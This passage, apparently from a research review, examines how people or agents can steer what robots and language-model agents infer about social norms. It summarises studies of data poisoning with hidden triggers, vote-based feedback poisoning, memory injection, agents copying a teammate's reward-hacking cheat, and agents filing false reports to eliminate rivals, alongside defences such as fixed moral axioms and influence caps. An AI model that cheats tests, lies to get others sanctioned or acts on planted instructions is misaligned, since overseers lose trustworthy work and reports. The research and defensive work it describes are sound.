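| 1 record in 100 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 record in 5 | 67% | 29% |

Most norms worth manipulating are about common situations, so they belong near the bottom of the table. The table's figures are enough to guarantee a shift, but a group may need fewer people. If all its members put their data into a single situation, such as the ward door, the model's answer changes once their records outweigh the rival answer's lead there. For a situation that makes up a fifth of ordinary data, with Δ at 1, that takes about 17 percent of all data instead of 67 percent.

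Erasing a signal can also take a large group. Suppose knowing the time of day changes the probability of an answer by 5 percentage points on average. Under the same paper's bound for erasing a signal, a group needs half the data to be sure that a perfect learner ignores the time of day in 90 percent of cases.

### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model to predict each person's skills and simulated a group whose members added an unusual symbol to their résumés. When the group also changed the labels on those résumés to a skill of its choice, the model reliably predicted that skill for résumés containing the symbol. The group needed fewer than 125 résumés to do this, well under 0.5 percent of the training data.

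The task was much harder when the group left the labels alone. The group then had to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1 and 5 percent of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, the model included the skill among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first.

The people a robot watches are closer to this second case. A porter chooses her actions, but she can't label them "permitted", because the robot infers that itself. The larger figure is therefore the better guide to norm inference, and even that figure is for a symbol that nobody else used.

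For such a symbol, ξ is zero, so by the bound a group of any size should succeed, even a single person. In practice, near-perfect control took up to about a hundred résumés. The analysis by Gauthier and colleagues helps explain the difference. In their version, the group's share of the data at the signal has to exceed the rival answer's lead by more than ε/(1 − ε), even if nobody else uses the signal. With ε at 0.01, that margin is about 1 percent of all the data. This fits the résumé experiments, where models trained for less time were harder to influence.

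Gauthier and colleagues also show that success rises in steps as the group grows. In each situation where the group plants its signal, the model's answer changes only once the group reaches a certain size, and that size differs between situations. The group's absolute size matters as well as its share of the platform's users, because members can pool their data to estimate what will work. A group made up of 1 percent of ten million users can therefore plan better than one made up of 1 percent of ten thousand.

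Large groups also have to persuade people to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, outsiders enjoy some fraction of what the group achieves without bearing the cost. Joining is worthwhile only if

success > cost / (1 − outsiders' fraction)

If the burden of joining equals a fifth of the benefit of success, and outsiders get half that benefit, the group must already succeed 40 percent of the time before a selfish person would join. A résumé symbol helps only the people who use it, but if the robots adopt a norm of staying out of the ward, every porter benefits, whether or not she took the detours. Because outsiders then get the full benefit, a selfish person has no reason to join, however often the group succeeds. Such a group needs loyalty, social pressure or a few members who care enough to take on the burden themselves.

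### Groups with compatible or conflicting aims

A learner may face several groups at once. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the bound to this case. For a perfect learner, the additional loss is

overlap × (combined share of groups that want other answers) / (own share)

Overlap is the share of the other groups' records that contain the same signal. Suppose the 1 percent group from the earlier example has a rival twice its size, with 2 percent of the data, and a tenth of the rival's records contain the first group's signal. The additional loss is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, so the first group's guarantee falls from 90 percent to about 70 percent.

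Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) analysed equally large groups in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. Groups that plant the same answer on the same signal count as one big group. If four groups use unrelated signals, each has a quarter of their combined strength. If they plant different answers on the same signal, none has any guarantee. In simulations where four groups held 40 percent of 500,000 records, the average guarantee was 97 percent when they were of similar size and agreed on the answer, and close to zero when they disagreed.

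The 2026 paper also tested the guarantees on models trained on artificial data and US Census records, with two groups holding 30 percent of the data. One common type of model met the guarantee in all 60 configurations and another in 58. In 17 of the 60, the guarantee was so weak that any result would have met it.

Battiloro and colleagues point out that planting is easier than unplanting, because a group can plant a rare or invented signal that hardly anyone else's data contradicts. A group that wants to unplant an answer, such as one trying to loosen a well-established norm, has to overcome all the support that the public already gives that answer.

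Groups can also interfere with each other unintentionally. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*. In some cases, groups that succeeded almost 100 percent of the time alone succeeded only about 25 percent of the time when both acted at once. In one case, the groups chose different symbols and different skills, but the software that splits text into units for the model treated the two symbols as identical. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. Two groups of hospital staff with unrelated aims could interfere with each other in the same way if the robot's sensors recorded their different behaviors as identical.

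Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to changing a norm. In a public dataset of 100,000 film ratings, groups of 10, 20 or 50 users changed their ratings of certain films to the highest or lowest score. They aimed to change everyone's recommendations, without using a hidden symbol. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, as did two groups that demoted different films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when the researchers had picked them to have very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

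Coordination within a group matters too. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when some members of the résumé group make mistakes, such as inserting the wrong symbol. For a group with 0.5 percent of the data, success fell from nearly 100 percent to below 60 percent as more members got both the symbol and the label wrong. A group half that size did better with a 10 percent error rate than this group did with a 40 percent one. Staff who informally agree to avoid a ward would probably make plenty of mistakes, so the figures for perfectly disciplined groups probably overstate what those staff could achieve.

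### Poisoning and the number of records

Studies of data poisoning report still smaller shares, but most of them plant a hidden trigger. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* describes an attack on about 2.3 percent of the training data for a simulated racing car. The car learned by *behavioral cloning*, in which a system copies demonstrated actions directly. The researchers added a small mark to some of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated and left the recorded actions unchanged. The trained car then accelerated in 96 percent of cases when it saw the mark, compared with 31 percent for a car trained on clean data. Without the mark it drove as well as before, scoring 839 points against 841. When the researchers showed the mark at critical moments, the average score fell from 833 to −4,732.

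For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

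The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more clean data made little difference to the attack. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

One reason Souly and colleagues give is that larger models learn more from each example. Another reason follows from Hardt and colleagues' bound. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so ξ is zero and a larger dataset adds no evidence against the planted behavior.

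Everyday norms don't have this property, because more data usually means more examples of people obeying them. The tolerant robot needs 55 crossings to outweigh 100 avoidances of the ward, and 561 to outweigh 1,000. A single crossing is always enough only for the strict robot.

The near-constant result therefore doesn't show that 250 people, or 250 acts, could overturn a widely observed norm. It is more relevant to false exceptions, because when a few people cross at times when hardly anyone else walks past, there are almost as few counterexamples as there are for a trigger phrase.

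### One user's votes

Many chatbots let users vote an answer up or down, and developers use the votes for further training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user with no special access who got a model to give false answers some of the time and then upvoted those answers. The main tests used a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from this user.

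In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal as much as 65 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. For made-up financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 percent. The model's general abilities hardly changed. When asked open questions, however, it went back to its original answers on both topics. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 votes, only 16 percent of the model's open answers repeated the falsehood.

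Votes for insecure computer code had a stronger effect, making the model use a particular insecure setting in 60 percent of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model toward something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. The insecure-code result is the closest of the poisoning results to a changed norm, because one person's votes changed which of two familiar ways of doing an ordinary task the model used by default, with no trigger.

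Hillel and colleagues also report that success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes. With 100 malicious votes and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. But the honest votes were about other subjects, so they did little to offset the attacker's. If thousands of other users had voted on the same question, her 100 votes would probably have had much less effect. Her influence on a norm depends on how her votes compare with other people's votes about the same conduct.

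A second training method produced weaker effects of 11 percent in multiple-choice tests and 5 percent in open answers. All the experiments used simulated feedback on small models, and commercial systems may filter votes in ways the researchers could not test.

### False records, selected behavior and changed behavior

These studies often group very different actions together as manipulated data. Souly and colleagues inserted documents that an attacker had written for the purpose, and the résumé group that changed its labels was supplying false records. A demonstrator can't do either just by behaving differently. In the racing study, the actions were real but the images were altered.

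Other data is real but incomplete, such as the recordings of Meta employees who could pause the software. Hillel and colleagues' attacker also relied on selection, because she could reward only answers that the model had produced. Her votes, like the changed film ratings, were real acts meant to influence what the model would learn. They are strategic demonstrations in the sense used here, although clicking on a rating takes far less effort than walking around a ward every day.

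In the ward example, suppose the ban is real and the tolerant robot would otherwise see 1,000 passages, 50 of them crossings. Someone with access to the records could tip the evidence against the ban by adding about 484 invented crossings. People who change their real behavior would need just as many, but they would have to make each crossing in front of colleagues who may object. If people could only keep some of their own passages off the record, they would have to hide about 91 percent of all the detours. Selection is therefore a weak tool for a minority when most people obey the norm, unless one person controls what everybody's recordings include.

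So the poisoning results carry over best when the learner counts invented and real records the same way. They provide little evidence about whether people would put in the effort, avoid sanctions or keep to a plan. Battiloro and colleagues also cite evidence that differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one record, can impede collective action.

The number of people needed depends on how many records each supplies. If a porter crosses a quiet ward 20 times a day and everyone else combined crosses it 40 times, she makes up a third of the traffic and could loosen the ban by herself. On a ward with 400 other crossings a day, it would take ten porters like her.

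## What language-model agents infer from the conduct of others

The hospital robot in these examples weighs evidence by a fixed formula, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate how far one more crossing will shift its beliefs. An agent built on a large language model instead reads an account of what has happened around it, puts the rule it infers into words, and acts on those words. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much one more crossing will matter to such an agent, because they can't calculate it in advance.

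### A community with invented rules

In *NormGym*, the benchmark for learning a community's rules from behavior, a language model controls one of six to ten agents in a small grid world, such as a café. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. The other agents are simple programs that pursue their own goals while obeying a norm the model has to infer, except for at least one that ignores the norm so that the model can also learn from violations.

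The 50 norms are all arbitrary, so that a model can't rely on customs it already knows. Twelve limit where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave by the left door. Eleven control how or when agents move, such as only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen set the shape of a queue, and eleven divide up seats, doors or space. An agent can break a norm, but every violation brings an immediate public sanction, a red X that marks the offender for one step. The offender also loses 20 points, the total it earns from both goals.

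The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it states what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. The researchers then freeze its final belief and test the newcomer in new episodes where the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

In the familiar layout, Claude Opus 5 achieved joint success in 55.3 percent of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 percent. None of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3 percent. Opus 5 reached 95.7 percent of its goals, so getting around was not the main difficulty. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose to 90.7 percent, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The human score of 88.0 percent uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people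 can learn the norms but doesn't measure how well the average person does. Opus 5 still scored 51.3 percent in layouts it had never seen, so it had learned more than habits for one room.

### Models learn mostly from their own mistakes

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every stated belief against the real norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then leveled off well short of the truth, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

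In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation in this world brings a sanction, so a single unsanctioned move should have refuted the belief. The Bayesian learner that divides its odds by about 50 after each unsanctioned violation would have dropped it after a few moves. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped it only when it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

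The researchers also checked whether the models were just copying what everyone did. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100 percent and gave all the neighbors an unrelated habit, either using the same exit or pausing after every step. The model's score stayed at 100 percent on six of the norms and fell on the other two, both of which banned a particular door. In one of those cases, the model inferred a rule about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the ban on the door. A shared habit can therefore sometimes lead a model to infer a false norm, though it usually did not in this small test.

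Models also invent rules without such prompting. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when only one existed. The judge classed 43 percent of its rules as spurious, meaning they were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it, and another 29 percent as repetitions of the task instructions. In one case Opus 5 correctly learned that the queue bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which uses a different method, made the same kind of error.

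The neighbors in *NormGym* were scripted programs that headed for their own goals regardless of what the newcomer would infer, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about deliberate loosening and tightening. It suggests that example alone has little effect in either direction. A porter who crosses the ward unchallenged might do little to weaken a language-model agent's existing belief in a ban. A porter who takes the long way around might have even less influence, because these models barely respond to compliance. Three detours bring the strict robot to even odds of a ban, but these models might ignore 30. They are still quite likely to invent a ban, though the porter would have little control over which one.

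A strategic demonstrator would probably do best by sanctioning the agent itself. A porter could scold the agent whenever it entered the ward, giving it the kind of evidence it learns from most. *NormGym* cannot show how well this would work, because its sanctions are always deserved and come from the simulation rather than from the neighbors.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Other experiments find that agents readily follow each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which agents exploit flaws in how their work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program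 pass the faulty test anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier programs, labeled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

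A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, without labels. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

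Models differ widely in how readily they copy cheating by other agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated, then showed their programs to other models as examples from a teammate. After ten examples from one of these cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. Hu and colleagues caution that a low rate can mean a model was unable to use the trick as well as unwilling to. The trick that spread best looked like ordinary testing code. On hard problems, cheating sometimes continued after the original cheater had left, and in one model's chains of agents, the justifications written into the code became more persuasive as the code was passed along.

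In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the first cheat, as a strategic agent would if it wanted its teammates to stop obeying a rule. The cheating agents themselves were only trying to pass a test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which undesired behavior seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

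### Why both findings can hold

A newcomer in *NormGym* has to discover a rule that nobody has told it, whereas the agents in Vaid's study had the rule in their instructions, and the record affected whether they obeyed it. An agent that is slow to infer an unknown rule from other agents' behavior can still be quick to drop a known one when others do.

The evidence also differed in form. Compliance in the café consists of many small movements that nothing marks as significant, while the shared record showed a complete program next to the word "accepted". Agents often cited that acceptance in their reasoning as grounds for copying. The prospect of acceptance had a strong effect even without an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

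Agents also benefited from copying the cheat, because honest programs always failed the faulty test and the record contained code that passed. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without mentioning a teammate, raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. Some of the copying therefore came from learning a technique rather than learning what the group permits, whereas a newcomer who watches another agent walk to a door rarely learns anything so useful.

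In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied how agents that know a rule respond to reading about what happened to somebody else. They gave twelve models the job of buying supplies for a company. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others, and the fine was small and unlikely. When the prompt added that another company had been fined, compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models.

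Language models can therefore respond strongly to a sanction against someone else when somebody describes it in words. A strategic demonstrator might influence an agent more by telling it that a colleague was punished than by staging the punishment in front of it.

Experiments on messages between agents had similar results. In one, where the record had no labels, 54 of 84 agents copied the cheat. A message from the cheater endorsing it barely changed that number, to 53, but a warning from an honest teammate reduced it to 18. In a separate experiment, a warning was less effective when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, with 82 percent of agents cheating after it, compared with 20 percent when the cheat was unlabeled.

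This might suggest that a teammate's words can make agents stricter about rules more easily than they can make them laxer. But the honest teammate was repeating a rule already in the agents' instructions. A warning about a rule that didn't exist might have much less effect.

How long the influence lasts depends on what an agent retains from earlier work. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if it had not. The notes evidently left out most of what had caused the difference, but other forms of memory preserve more.

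### From one episode to a standing rule

Many agents store their experience between sessions. When a session ends, a memory system condenses the record of what happened and saves the result. When the next request arrives, the system looks up the entries that seem relevant and shows them to the model:

new memory = write(old memory, record of the session)

next context = retrieve(new memory, next request)

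The writing step can turn a single event into a rule. Suppose an agent sees a porter cut through the ward during a fire drill and saves the note "staff may use the ward as a shortcut." The tolerant robot would weigh that crossing against all its other observations, but the agent's note leaves out the fire drill and the fact that the agent saw this happen only once. In every later session, the agent may read the note as an established fact.

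*MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tested how easily such conclusions go wrong. It used 1,016 cases built from simulated work scenarios, each with a clean and a manipulated version of the agent's experience. In the false-evidence cases, fabricated records replaced some of the real ones. In the false-scope cases, every record was true, but the researchers changed which contexts the records covered, so that a practice right for one setting looked like a general policy.

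The table gives the percentage of questions on which the manipulated memory produced the wrong behavior the researchers intended. It counts only questions that the model answered properly both with no memory and with a clean memory.

| Model | False evidence, multiple choice | False evidence, free answer | False scope, multiple choice | False scope, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.1 | 25.2 | 46.9 | 52.9 |
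| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44.1 | 44.3 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.7 | 49.1 | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 64.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.5 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 74.3 |

Each model has its own set of eligible questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Claude Sonnet 5 still stands out because it resisted fabricated records better than any other model, but true records from the wrong context misled it more than twice as often. A strategic demonstrator can create a false exception using only true records, by behaving as she likes in one setting and leaving the agent to generalize.

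The resulting error is also hard to notice. With the manipulated memory, DeepSeek V4 Flash still behaved correctly in 99.4 percent of situations within the original scope, but in only 26.7 percent of those outside it. A hospital that tested its robot only in the place where the robot had learned would find almost nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues tried five defenses on this model, and the best reduced the false-scope figure only from 70.4 to 63.8 percent.

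Choosing which true experiences an agent kept had a similar effect, as pausing the recording at Meta might have done. When the researchers kept a slanted selection from a fixed pool of experiences, agents answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly in 52 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved correctly in 29 percent of cases with the slanted selection and in 96 percent of the same cases with the whole pool. Changing the order in which an agent processed the same experiences could also change its behavior.

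As in the data-poisoning studies, the researchers arranged the agents' experience themselves. The figures therefore measure how sensitive the agents are, not what a porter could achieve through her own conduct.

A false rule can also spread within an agent's memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to something an agent read and then followed the agent through its later tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Sometimes the original entry stayed in memory. In other cases the agent acted on it and saved a record of having done so, which added a second entry supporting the false rule. An agent that has stored the ward shortcut could likewise use it, note that the delivery went well, and later find two entries in favor of the shortcut although it had seen only one porter.

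Memory entries can also go unused for a long time before they affect behavior. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents so that assistants would save false claims about their users. GPT-5.5 saved the claim in up to 99.8 percent of attempts. With a separate program managing the memory, the false claim affected behavior in 41 to 74 percent of later conversations, counting failures at every stage. Both this study and *MemoryDojo* used written instructions, which plant a rule more directly than letting an agent watch somebody act. Their results are therefore better evidence of how long a false rule lasts than of how easily behavior alone could create one.

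Learned rules can become too strict as well as too loose. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) found that one episode could make a self-updating security policy refuse legitimate requests, and that this sometimes happened without an attacker.

### Agents that misuse sanctions

Sanctions affect what these agents infer more than any other evidence does, so it matters whether agents impose them honestly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that some do not. They simulated three competitive settings, in which agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. All the agents knew the norms and could report violations. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more.

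Half the agents were "bad". Some of these ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice and insecure code, data unrelated to reporting or the three settings. In the marketing and chatbot settings, bad agents' reports were false much more often than good agents' reports. Some bad agents, but no good ones, reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. As a result, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones in those two settings.

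At the lake, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, while a fishing agent benefits most from removing those that overfish. Bad agents that were prompted to win at all costs, rather than fine-tuned, filed so many false reports at the lake that most agents were gone within three rounds.

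These agents made false reports to remove their rivals, not to teach a false norm, but the reports could still mislead a learner that was watching. If agents punish good and bad conduct about equally often, the likelihood ratio of punishment is close to 1, so it carries almost no information about what the rules forbid. As with staged scoldings, a learner that took the false reports at face value would infer prohibitions from them. Ye and Steinhardt did not include such a learner, since all their agents already knew the norms at the start.

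They did look for ways to make reporting harder to abuse. The most consistent method gives every agent a reputation, which determines how much weight its reports carry:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that a checking model has confirmed, f is the number that turned out to be false, and k sets how severely false reports count. Every agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. Each false report carries a larger penalty than the one before, so an agent can't make up for steady lying with an equal number of honest reports. With k at 3, an agent that has filed ten true and ten false reports has a reputation of about 0.07. If true and false reports counted equally, its reputation would be 0.52.

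This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. But it depends on a checker that already knows the norms and can compare each report with them. A newcomer still trying to work out the norms from the sanctions has no such checker.

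## Learning methods that resist misleading behavior

An AI that knew a few norms for certain before it started observing people could check what it learned from them against those norms. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) presents such a system. It starts with five moral principles, and nothing people later tell it can override them.

### Fixed moral principles

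The design relies on a distinction from the work of the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel on moral development. Moral norms rest on principles, such as avoiding harm, that hold regardless of what a community does. Conventional norms, such as which arm to salute with, rest only on the community's practice. Olson and Forbus want a machine to learn conventions from the people around it but derive moral norms from principles.

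Four of the five principles, or axioms, are prohibitions on harming others, unfairness, hindering people's freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth is a duty to help. The system applies the prohibitions using the rule that if an act is forbidden, so is every more specific version of it. Its database of everyday facts implies that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it, so the system infers that kicking a dog is forbidden and treats this conclusion as knowledge. It treats what people tell it as belief, which it adopts only when it has no knowledge about the question. It therefore still classifies kicking dogs as wrong, however often people say that it is good.

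To test this, Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of bad behavior from studies of moral development and reversed the verdicts. In this "Inverted World", hitting people and eating with one's fingers were both obligatory. They trained the system on the reversed verdicts, with and without the axioms, and then asked it about the 109 distinct cases. An answer was correct if it matched the real verdict on a moral case or the Inverted World verdict on a convention.

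| Cases | Right without axioms | Right with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral, based on the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| All moral cases | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The axioms therefore blocked every false lesson about a moral prohibition but almost no real learning. The only convention the system did not learn was that pupils may talk back to their teacher, because it had linked talking back to harm.

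It failed on duties because a specific duty implies a more general one instead of the other way around. A duty to donate implies a duty to help, but someone could fulfill a duty to help without donating. Olson and Forbus suggest adding more specific duties, such as donating once a year.

Some of their choices made the test easier. They relabeled cases to fit their principles where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, and they added missing concepts to the database by hand. They also trained the system on statements that an act was obligatory, so it never had to infer a norm from what people did. The block should also work on norms inferred from conduct, since it applies to a conclusion regardless of its source. But a robot that learns from conduct would first have to recognize that what it sees is harm, and the experiment didn't test that.

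The axioms also protect only the norms that follow from them. A ban on cutting through a hospital ward would usually be a convention, so the system would learn a false version of it as readily as it learned the Inverted World's table manners. If the ban exists to protect patients from infection, it follows from the axiom about harm, but the robot can derive it only if it knows how infections spread. If the robot also learns such facts from people, a strategic demonstrator who can't change the axioms could try to mislead it about the facts.

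One objection is that somebody has to choose the axioms. Olson and Forbus reply that moral first principles are universal and don't depend on culture. "Some acts are wrong, full stop," they write, and they hold that a society that sees suicide bombing as a duty is mistaken. Their reply is persuasive for the clearest cases, but it doesn't settle who should choose the axioms or decide what counts as harm, as the example of the teacher shows.

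A minority benefits from fixed principles when the majority approves of harming it. But it loses if the designers wrongly classify one of its customs as harmful, because then nothing its members say or do can correct the robot. And if a society changes its mind about what counts as harm, the robot's behavior will change only after someone updates its database.

### Allowing for people who mislead

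For norms that no axiom covers, a learner can allow for some demonstrators being strategic. The most thorough version is the game of hidden objectives that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which the learner works out its best strategy against the player who knows the truth. They solve the game by breaking it into a series of one-stage games, and find the learner's strategy by solving a second, related game. This approach suits a learner that faces an enemy, but most hospital staff are honest, and a robot that treated them all as enemies would discard most of what they could teach it.

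It makes more sense to assume that a few people mislead and the rest don't. Suppose the strict robot at the ward, which believes nobody breaks a ban, also assumes that 10 percent of people would always avoid the ward to mislead it, whether or not a ban exists. If there is a ban, everyone avoids the ward. If there isn't, the chance that a given person avoids it n times in a row is 0.1 for the misleaders plus 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ for everyone else. That person's avoidances therefore multiply the odds of a ban by

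1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ)

This is 3.6 after one avoidance and 9.3 after three, and never exceeds 10. Two porters who each walk around once now count for more than one porter who does so forty times. If the robot starts with 1 percent confidence in a ban, one persistent person can raise it only to 9 percent, two to about 50 percent, and three to about 91 percent.

The tolerant robot assumes that people break a real ban 5 percent of the time, so too much obedience becomes suspicious. One person's avoidances can multiply the robot's odds that the ban is real by at most about 8, which happens after four walks. After forty walks without a violation, the multiplier drops to about 2, because an honest person would probably have slipped by then.

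The same approach limits how much people can loosen the norm a robot infers. If the strict robot assumes that 10 percent of people would always cross to mislead it, a single crossing divides its odds of a ban by about 8 instead of ruling the ban out permanently.

This cap is a simple variant of a method that Peter Huber published in 1965. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) explains that Huber's test lowers any likelihood ratio above an upper threshold to that threshold, and raises any ratio below a lower threshold to the lower one. Huber proved that with the right thresholds, no other test does better in the worst case. The ward robot treats everything one person does as a single observation and limits how much that observation counts.

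Designers of online voting systems use similar limits. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) requires that removing any one voter's input must not change any result by more than a fixed amount. *Solidago* (2022), a scoring system for the Tournesol platform, caps each contributor's influence in proportion to their voting right.

The weak point is that the designer has to assume the 10 percent figure. According to *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015), nobody can estimate the share of bad data without knowing something about what the bad data look like. If the robot assumes 1 percent, the cap rises to 100 and one person can bring the robot to even odds. If it assumes 20 percent, the cap falls to 5 and three people are needed.

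Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of hypotheses, slightly underestimating the share of bad data eventually makes Huber's test no better than a coin toss, however much data it has. Slightly overestimating the share can greatly increase the amount of data needed. They chose these pairs to show how severe the effects can be, and they also prove that a small enough share of bad data makes little difference.

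The cap fails if people collude, because it assumes that each person decides independently whether to mislead. Three porters who agree on a plan can make the robot 91 percent sure of a ban it initially thought 1 percent likely. One person whom the robot mistakes for three can do the same, so the cap also depends on reliable identity checks. The robot could instead assume a 10 percent chance that everyone it has watched belongs to a single plot. But then all their avoidances together could multiply the odds of a ban by no more than 10, so the robot could never become more than 9 percent sure of the same ban.

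The cap also limits what the robot can learn from honest people. If an infection-control nurse is the only person who knows about a real ban, the strict robot gives the ban a probability of 9 percent after her forty detours, the same as it would after a liar's. The cap slows the robot's response to real changes in norms too. Suppose the hospital lifts a ban that the robot is 99.9 percent sure of. If the robot allows for people who always cross, four different people must cross before its probability for the ban falls below 50 percent, which might take minutes on a busy ward or weeks on a quiet one.

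### Letting the learner choose the situation

A strategic demonstrator can lead a learner to infer a false exception to a norm by choosing to act when few others are around. The learner can remove that choice by deciding what the demonstrator shows it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method in which the learner picks where each demonstration starts and ends.

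The learner uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every point and the uncertainty of each estimate. Among the places where the edge of the forbidden region might lie, it finds the one with the greatest uncertainty. It then picks a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted route would probably touch that place. After the demonstration, it updates the model and chooses again.

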